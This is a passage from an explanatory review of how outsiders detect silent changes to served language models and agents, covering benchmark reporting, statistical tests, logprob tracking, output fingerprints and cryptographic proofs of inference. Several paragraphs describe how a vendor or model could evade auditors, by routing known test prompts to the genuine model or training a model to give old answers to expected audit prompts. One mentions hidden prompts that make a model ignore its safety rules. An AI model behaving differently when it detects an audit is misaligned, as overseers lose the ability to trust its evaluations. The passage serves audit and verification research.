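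### Retired models

Many published studies use models that have already been retired or soon will be. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 5,242 biomedical papers whose abstracts named at least one of the 50 most commonly used models. In 42% of the 8,931 mentions of these models, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

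Peer review takes up much of the time that a model is available. In one study, a third of the 172 papers that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic retired it in October 2025. The study counted a model as available for as long as its name was, so it missed any silent updates and probably understates how often the version a paper used is gone by publication.

Models can also disappear within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that ran its tests between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it named were gone. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports that a team repeating earlier work on code repair had to finish its Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs before Anthropic's cut-off date for the model. Version pinning doesn't prevent this, since a pinned version lasts only until the vendor retires it. After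 that, researchers can regrade saved outputs but can't run the model on new tasks.

Model retirement is only one of the obstacles to repeating published work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) began with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both partially. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to language models. The rest were largely problems that also affect other software engineering research, and eight of the studies didn't report which model they used.

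### What benchmark papers leave out

Two reports gave scores about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Mahdi Naser Moghadasi and Faezeh Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two researchers then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers to see how much each disclosed about its tests, and published the results in May 2026 as *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*.

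The audit scored each paper on how fully it disclosed five things: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. Each was scored 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and the paper's overall score was the average. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while the four on static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions without tools, averaged 0.66.

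None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. The cost would help someone repeating a test tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of many. Some papers gave a label for a packaged copy of the environment, but the maintainers can later attach the same label to different contents. A digest, a code computed from the contents, would avoid this.

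The researchers' scores don't support their suggestion that the agent papers' average is lower partly because those papers also had to describe a harness, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks. Without the harness category, the agent papers' mean would fall slightly, to 0.36. Cost explains more of the gap, but not all of it. Without the cost category, the means would be 0.47 for agent benchmarks and 0.71 for static ones.

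A single auditor scored each paper in one pass, and the researchers expect that a second auditor might change two or three individual scores. For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the public code repository's documentation, which may have lowered their scores. The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well later users report their tests. It measured only disclosure, so a careful experiment can score badly if its paper leaves out details.

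### Is a fall from 60 to 50 a real decline?

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 booking tasks in March and 50 of 100 different tasks of the same kind in June. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two scores would typically vary by chance. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the variance (the square of the standard error) is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of the two scores add up:

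√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = √0.0049 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

The ten-point drop is not statistically significant, because by convention a difference must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 13.7 points. The agent may still have changed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a four-point improvement to a 24-point decline. If its true pass rate had fallen from 60% to 50%, a test of this size would have missed the decline about 70% of the time.

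With 400 tasks in each month and the same pass rates, the standard error would halve to 3.5 points. The drop would then be 2.9 standard errors, which is significant.

Repeated runs also reduce the uncertainty, but only part of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation in an agent's answers to the same task from the variation due to the choice of tasks. In the example, the standard error is 7 points, so the variance is 49. Suppose 16 of that comes from the agent's answers and 33 from the choice of tasks. If the tester runs every task four times and averages the results, the 16 falls to 4 and the 33 stays the same, so the standard error falls to √37, or about 6.1 points. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at √33, or about 5.7 points, because the June tasks might still have been harder.

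A paired test deals with this by using the same tasks both times. If the agent passes 45 tasks in both months, 15 only in March and 5 only in June, the totals are still 60 and 50, but the standard error now depends mainly on the 20 tasks whose results changed. It is √(15 + 5 − 10²/100) = √19, or 4.4 points, so the ten-point drop is now significant. Of the variance of 19, the same 16 comes from the agent's answers and only 3 from the tasks. Repeats are now much more useful, because four runs of each task reduce the variance to 4 + 3 = 7 and the standard error to 2.6 points.

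| Test design | Total runs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the decline (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 different tasks each month, one run each | 200 | 7.0 | −4 to 24 |
| 100 different tasks each month, four runs each | 800 | 6.1 | −2 to 22 |
| 400 different tasks each month, one run each | 800 | 3.5 | 3 to 17 |
| Same 100 tasks both months, one run each | 200 | 4.4 | 1 to 19 |
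| Same 100 tasks both months, four runs each | 800 | 2.6 | 5 to 15 |

The benefit depends on the tasks and the agent, but Wang found a similar pattern in real benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each solve about half would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. With pairing and repeated runs, a gap of two to four points would be enough.

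Pairing works only if the tasks stay the same, so the hotel tester would need a dummy booking site with the same rooms and prices in both months. The tester should also keep the tasks private, because an agent trained on them could improve on those 100 bookings without improving on others. A significant drop doesn't show what caused it. If all the June runs took place on one busy afternoon, slow servers could explain the drop just as well as an update.

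## How can an outsider detect an unannounced change?

For any prompt, a model has some probability of producing each possible answer. An outsider can look for a silent update by collecting answers to the same prompt in, say, March and June, and running a two-sample test of the hypothesis that these probabilities were the same in both months.

A test for unannounced changes can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Testers usually accept a false alarm rate of 5% and then prefer the method with the most power, the probability of detecting a real change.

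To check whether a closed agent changed between March and June, a tester needs answers collected in March. Someone who first becomes suspicious in June has nothing to compare the agent's current answers with, unless another person was already monitoring it. Auditors of open-weight models have an easier job because they can download the weights and sample from the original version whenever they like.

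Outsiders have to look for changes in the outputs themselves because they can't rely on a label from the vendor. OpenAI's older programming interface returns a code with each response, called the system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes from six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names over two months, always with the same prompt, settings and account. The pinned versions each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name. A tester who treated each new code as an update would have reported updates constantly. OpenAI has since deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface.

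### Repeating a benchmark

The most familiar method is to rerun the same tasks and compare the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4. The scores are easy to understand, but they reduce each answer to right or wrong, so they don't change when a model switches from recommending one unsuitable hotel to recommending another.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether benchmarks can detect quantization, which means storing a model's weights less precisely to save money. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at its original precision and 77.84% after quantization to 8 bits. On a set of maths problems, the quantized version scored slightly higher. An auditor who ran each test only once would have little chance of telling the two versions apart. A customer might reasonably not care about a change this small,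 but similar scores on these tests don't guarantee similar behaviour on other tasks.

Benchmarks are also expensive to repeat often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, and its creator stopped after 40 days.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the answers, without marking them right or wrong. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, each an excerpt from Wikipedia for the model to continue, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. They then counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If P and Q are equal, an answer from P should match an answer from Q about as well as it matches another answer from P. The distance between the distributions,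 known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q).

Suppose a model answers with a single token, the name of a hotel. In March it names hotels A, B and C with probabilities of 62%, 35% and 3%, and in June with probabilities of 40%, 55% and 5%. Two answers match 50.8% of the time if both are from March, 46.5% if both are from June, and 44.2% if one is from each month. The distance between the two distributions is 0.508 + 0.465 − 2 × 0.442 = 0.089. It would be zero if they were identical.

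Two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the researchers drew both samples from the original model 1,000 times and recorded the distance between them each time. Their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). It could also detect fine-tuning on a small set of programming examples, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful to outsiders, who don't know what a vendor has changed and can't write prompts aimed at it.

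In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that could affect the output. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. These were other companies' copies of open models, so the results don't directly measure how often closed vendors change their own models, but the same test can compare a closed model's answers from two dates.

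A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. Sometimes two endpoints were far apart because both were nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

Later studies found the test weaker than the original results suggest. Cai and colleagues found that it had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit quantization of smaller models. It did better with larger models, but its power fell to about the level of chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a missing space could cause a false alarm. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one place and spoiled the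 position-by-position comparison. The test flagged this provider every time before the researchers restored the space, and 21% of the time afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues propose a test based on ranks. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the provider and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then finds the percentile of the provider's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the percentiles should be spread evenly, with about ten of the provider's 100 answers in the top tenth. If 30 are in the top tenth, the models probably differ.

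The rank test takes its prompts from real conversations and sends each one only once, so the provider can't easily recognise the audit. In the researchers' experiments, it was better than model equality testing at detecting hidden prompts that made a model ignore its safety rules. Like model equality testing, it almost always missed 8-bit quantization in two of the three models tested. Its main drawback is that the auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed agent.

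### Logprob tracking

If the probability of a token falls from 90% to 85%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs nearly 700 answers from before the change and nearly 700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tester who can see logprobs needs far fewer, because they give the probabilities directly.

Chauvin and colleagues send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. Even when nobody has updated the model, these numbers vary from one request to the next because of rounding and differences in how servers group requests. The researchers therefore repeat the request N times in each period and average each token's logprob. Their statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of means:

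S = (1/n) × Σ |mean logprob of token *i* in period 1 − mean logprob of token *i* in period 2|,

where n is the number of different tokens seen. If a token is missing from one response's list, they give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Suppose there are two tokens, and their mean logprobs move from (−0.11, −2.30) to (−0.16, −1.95). In ordinary probabilities, the first token has gone from about 90% to 85% and the second from 10% to 14%. Then

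S = (|−0.11 + 0.16| + |−2.30 + 1.95|) / 2 = (0.05 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.20.

The rarer token contributes most of the total because logarithms measure relative changes, and its probability has risen by about two fifths.

A permutation test shows whether 0.20 is more than chance would produce. The tester mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups of N, calculates S again, and repeats this many times. If nothing changed between March and June, the dates on the responses are irrelevant and the real S should be similar to the shuffled values. If only eight of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.008 and the tester rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. The test doesn't require new samples from the original model, which is usually no longer available with a closed agent.

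To measure how well logprob tracking detects changes, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 conversations, and deleted weights or added random noise in others. They compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. Each accuracy figure in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

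| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |

Logprob tracking is only slightly more accurate than the benchmark overall, and their intervals overlap, but it costs less than a thousandth as much. It can also detect much smaller changes. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, whereas the smallest loss reliably detected was one in 16 with the benchmark and half with model equality testing. None of the methods was good at detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes the model much less.

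The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and, judging by the researchers' token counts, one response per prompt each hour. Collecting ten responses per prompt each hour would cost ten times as much, which for logprob tracking is still only about $1.40 a year. The accuracy results are harder to apply to commercial agents because the largest model in the experiment had eight billion parameters.

### False alarms in continuous monitoring

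A 5% false alarm rate is tolerable for a single test, but a monitor that tests a model every hour will raise an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day, or about 438 a year, even if the model never changes. Monitoring 189 endpoints this way would produce about 227 false alarms a day, too many to investigate.

A stricter significance threshold would reduce false alarms. To average one false alarm per endpoint per year, each hourly test would need a threshold of 1/8,760, or about 0.01%. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't measure p-values that small. A stricter threshold also wouldn't filter out real but trivial differences, which a sensitive test will detect given enough data.

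When Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints, they stopped using p-values. Every hour they calculated S for the latest 24 responses against the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1.0. The first condition allows for endpoints whose logprobs are naturally unstable, and the second excludes small shifts on endpoints that are normally very steady.

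This rule almost eliminates chance alarms, but it makes the monitor much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the earlier example, with an S of 0.20, wouldn't count. Short faults are also hard to catch. A four-hour fault affects only four of the 24 responses in a window, so S can exceed 1.0 only if the fault moves their logprobs by more than 6 on average, a 400-fold change in probability. A routing error like the one that initially affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests would hardly move the averages.

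*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats continuous monitoring as a search for the unknown time at which a sequence of measurements changes from one distribution to another. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold. A slight shift that lasts for weeks would eventually trigger an alarm, even if no single day looked unusual.

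### What monitoring 189 endpoints found

The field study covered 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025. The researchers added endpoints at different times, and the total observation time was 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year). They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. Two of the 37 were on free versions of models whose paid versions also changed, so there were slightly fewer separate events.

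Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models. The company running such a model can change its precision, software or settings, even though users might expect these models to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. The few changes to closed models included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate there would have been about six, so these endpoints were probably steadier than most. The data are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint-year (3/6.9, at 95% confidence and assuming changes are independent). The data also cover only changes large enough to meet the strict rule, in models reached through the programming interface. They would not show changes to ChatGPT's router or system prompt, even if OpenAI made them every week.

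In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change, so how many of the 37 were real is unknown.

### Border inputs

Many endpoints don't return logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved similar sensitivity from the output text alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

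A model gives each token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by g, then at temperature T the software picks the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). When the scores are tied, this is 50%. If an update then raises one score by 0.05, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51.2%, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens equally often now almost always produces the same one.

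Low temperatures help detect a change only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If two tokens' scores differ by 1 and the update reduces the gap to 0.95, the software at a low temperature picks the same token practically every time, both before and after the update. In the two-token case, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is p(1 − p)Δ²/T², where p is the probability of the first token, Δ is the change in the gap, and T is the temperature. For a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, but for any other prompt p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T² and the ratio falls to zero. Researchers have proved that the same is true with a full vocabulary, for almost every small change to the weights.

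In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding creates some, and small variations between requests can tip a near-tie either way. To find these border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. Trying 1,000 prompts found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester has to search again for each model.

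The researchers sample each border input 50 times to establish a baseline. At each later check, they send five of these inputs three times each and measure how far the answers have moved from the baseline. They need several inputs because one with two equally likely tokens will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. All five inputs would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵).

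On altered open-weight models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year with hourly checks. Model equality testing, also run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Logprob tracking costs only $0.14 a year because it sends one request an hour instead of the 15 this method sends; the cost per request is about the same.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight, counting only changes that lasted at least four days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model on 29 January. This is better confirmation than the logprob study obtained, but it covers only one of the eight cases. Most of the endpoints were cheap, with average prices about a tenth of those the researchers use for GPT-4.1,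 so the results may not represent the leading closed models.

Hidden reasoning can defeat the method, because the tester can't see the model's first token. This happened with two models on Amazon's cloud service.

A cruder test does work on current closed models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with stored answers from the official endpoint. They tried this on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four they analysed in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

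The test was designed to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model. A new system prompt or setting can also trigger it, which the researchers consider a problem, but someone looking for silent updates would want to know about those changes too. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time under the largest changes to its instructions and settings, although the model was the same. The researchers didn't try small fine-tuning updates, which might leave a model's favourite colour unchanged.

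### What these tests can miss

Logprob tracking is possible on only a minority of endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues got logprobs from 164 of the 710 endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned up to 20 logprobs per token and Anthropic's returned none. Vendors can also make monitoring more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, with no reason in the error message, though it still accepted such requests through its own interface.

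A vendor could recognise the test and treat it differently, since an account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could send known benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis consider a vendor that trains an updated model to give the old answers to the prompts it expects from auditors. Both papers describe possible attacks and don't accuse any particular vendor. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a vendor caught doing this would suffer more than one caught making an undisclosed update. Testers can make evasion harder by sending varied, ordinary-looking prompts from several accounts, but they lose some of the savings from sending a single letter.

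Even without evasion, a pass shows only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. For example, a test that sends only the prompt "x" will miss a tightened filter on questions about weapons, because the model's reply to "x" will be the same as before. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model.

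A tester can't tell from an alarm what changed or whether the change matters. In one of the 37 suspected changes, on the provider Chutes, only the text of the tokens changed and their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues therefore see logprob tracking as a cheap first check for deciding when to run a more thorough one. For the hotel-booking agent, the thorough check would be to repeat the bookings on the dummy site.

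### Monitoring a whole agent

All these methods test a model's short answers, usually through the API. They would have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, because those changes didn't affect the API. To detect such changes, an outsider has to monitor the agent that customers use. Each sample is then a complete task with all its tool calls, which costs far more than a single token and varies much more between runs.

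MarginLab, an independent group, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. It uses Anthropic's own command-line program, so its results reflect changes to the product as well as the model. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the daily pass rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400 tasks. In the Hacker News discussion *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, qwesr123 pointed out that the tracker was showing a significant fall of about 4% over a month. A fall of that size wouldn't normally be significant after a week.

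Shorter problems could pass unnoticed. The system prompt line that lowered Claude Code's performance by 3% on one test was in place for only four days. The tracker runs 200 tasks in that time, and the threshold for that many tasks would be about seven points.

The tracker also can't show what caused a drop in performance. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* notes that MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code. A drop could therefore come from an announced update to the program or a silent change on Anthropic's servers. Running an old release alongside the new one would help separate these causes, as long as Anthropic's servers accept the old release. If only the new release got worse, the program would be the likely cause.

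Pass rates leave out most of what an agent does. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from carrying out an action to asking a human. If the hotel agent handles the same 200 saved requests in March and June, and the type of outcome changes for 30 of them, the share is 15%. However, an unchanged agent's outcomes also vary between runs. If two runs on the same day in March already differed on 24 requests, or 12%, the June result is hardly evidence of an update. The measure also misses changes within a type of outcome, such as a switch from booking refundable rooms to booking non-refundable ones.

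Records of the agent's tool calls can show more. *Agent Drift* (2026) combines 12 measures of an agent's stability, including how often it chooses each tool, the order in which it uses them and the values it enters. Suppose the hotel agent used to search, open a hotel's page, read the cancellation terms and book, and now it skips the terms. A tester could find the missing step in the logs of a dummy hotel site before any customer lost money on a non-refundable room.

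*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring the reasoning an agent writes before each action as well as its results, because an agent can reach the same result in a different way. A shift in this text is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the agent's underlying reasoning has changed. Companies can monitor this text in agents they run themselves, but outsiders can do so only if the vendor shows it to them.

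No one has yet published a set of altered agents like the altered models that Chauvin and colleagues used to compare their methods. Researchers could build one from an open-weight model and a public harness by making known changes, such as rewording the system prompt, removing a tool or clearing the memory too often. They could then measure how many runs each monitor needs to detect each change, and how often it raises a false alarm.

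## Can a vendor prove that the tested version is the one in use?

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version" in its launch text, which Willison quotes. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and it wasn't the version available to the public, as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out.

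LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the variant's answers were consistently longer than usual and had more formatting and emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules. It then ranked the released version, which finished below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

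LMArena could check the released version of Llama because its weights are public. If the model had been closed, LMArena would have had to ask the vendor for the released version and trust that the vendor supplied it. Outsiders can sometimes detect a substitution from the outputs alone, but a vendor that wants to be believed can offer better evidence.

### Version names, change logs and signed records

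A dated version name is the easiest assurance for a vendor to give, since it only requires keeping old versions running for a while, but it relies on the vendor's word. The name of Meta's variant, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", included a date and marked the model as experimental, but its score still appeared in the publicity for a different model.

A name may also refer only to the model's weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites tests of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools, which matters a great deal in an agent. A change log would help if it covered the serving software, prompt and tools, but outsiders can't tell whether a vendor has left something out.

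A vendor could also sign a record of each reply. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The record might contain the time, the version name, the conversation, and digests of the system prompt, filters and tools. If the hotel agent's prompt had one digest in March and another in June, the tester would know that the prompt had changed without reading it.

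Signing takes little effort. The tester still has to trust the vendor to fill in the record truthfully, but a false entry would be a signed false statement. A court or a whistleblower could compare it with the company's internal records. A signature would also stop a vendor from claiming that a tester invented an embarrassing transcript.

### Re-running outputs on reference weights

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again and compare the outputs with the vendor's. They won't match exactly, because of rounding and random sampling. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness by using the same seed, the number from which software generates its random choices.

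In one sampling method, the software adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the random seed can add the same amounts. More than 98% of tokens then match, and for the rest the auditor measures how far the total for the agent's choice falls below the highest total. For example, if the auditor's totals are 2.33 for hotel B and 2.10 for hotel A, the gap is zero if the agent chose B and 0.23 if it chose A. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.23, but a gap of 5 would be suspicious. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs on different chips.

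The researchers tested this on three open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters. They could detect quantization to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory of a conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Models usually cost a few dollars per million tokens to run, so checking 5,000 tokens would cost a cent or two.

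The vendor has to disclose its sampling procedure and let customers choose the seed. At temperature zero the auditor doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest vendor could use the proper model only for temperature-zero requests. The auditor must also decide which differences are acceptable. With one model, the researchers found that switching to another common software package caused deviations about as large as those from the 8-bit memory, even though nothing was misconfigured.

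*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints a model's output using activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. For every 32 tokens, the provider compresses the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor runs the same text through the reference model and compares fingerprints. Activations depend on all the preceding text, including the system prompt, and *TOPLOC* detected every altered system prompt tested. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold missed small changes such as quantization. Their own fingerprint detects 4-bit quantization from two tokens and is 25–75% smaller than existing ones.

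A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A vendor could insert the name of a hotel that pays commission into an answer, run the genuine model over the edited text and send a valid fingerprint. The seed check would expose this, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both where the stakes are high.

All these methods require the model's weights, so a closed vendor's customers can't use them. The vendor can use them to check its own servers, and might more quickly find faults like those that affected Claude in 2025.

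### Secure hardware

Some chips can report which software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with this key, a process called attestation. If a later digest matches the one recorded during the test, the tester knows that the software is the same without seeing it.

Anthropic has described a set of such tools, called Confidential Inference, which keeps data encrypted except on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. The company's stated aims include protecting users' data and its own model weights, but the same attestation reports could also help evaluators. The digest can cover prompts, filters and the harness as well as the model, if the vendor includes them in the software the machine loads, but it won't reveal a change to a prompt downloaded after the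 machine starts. Attestation should slow the model far less than a cryptographic proof would, because the chip doesn't have to prove each calculation.

Attestation requires the tester to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who can physically reach the machine. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, attestation for Nvidia's H100 chip is available now, but its guarantees don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap when the vendor is under suspicion, because the chips are in its own building or that of a cloud company it pays.

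### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the vendor or its hardware. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the vendor to one set of weights. For each reply, it computes a proof that those weights produced the reply. The proof encodes every step of the calculation so that a single false step would cause errors almost everywhere in the encoding. A checker therefore needs to examine only a few randomly chosen places. In *Sable*, a system from the company MoonMath.ai, each attempt to get a false proof accepted has at most about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of success.

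Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a 2024 system took up to fifteen minutes per run for models with up to 13 billion parameters. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) cited that system and still described the state of the art as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. Researchers have since reduced the slowdown. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

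Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic developed with outside collaborators and published in November. Pogorelec (2026) suggests in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators could use it to confirm that a vendor is serving the model they tested. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic also suggests regulators could use such proofs to make companies serve only approved models. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute.

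| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics chip | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Computing time compared with ordinary serving | about 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
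| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The comparisons with ordinary serving use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. A third company, Attestable, reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze found that, as of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing that would let others repeat the test.

FlashProve and Sable also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, and if the vendor cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the point at which the reply stops. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers all the tokens generated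 from a prompt.

Sable is unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a few weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a customer could reconstruct them all. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but each commitment covers only about 16 million requests. A new commitment to the same weights would presumably look different, so the vendor would also have to prove that the weights hadn't changed.

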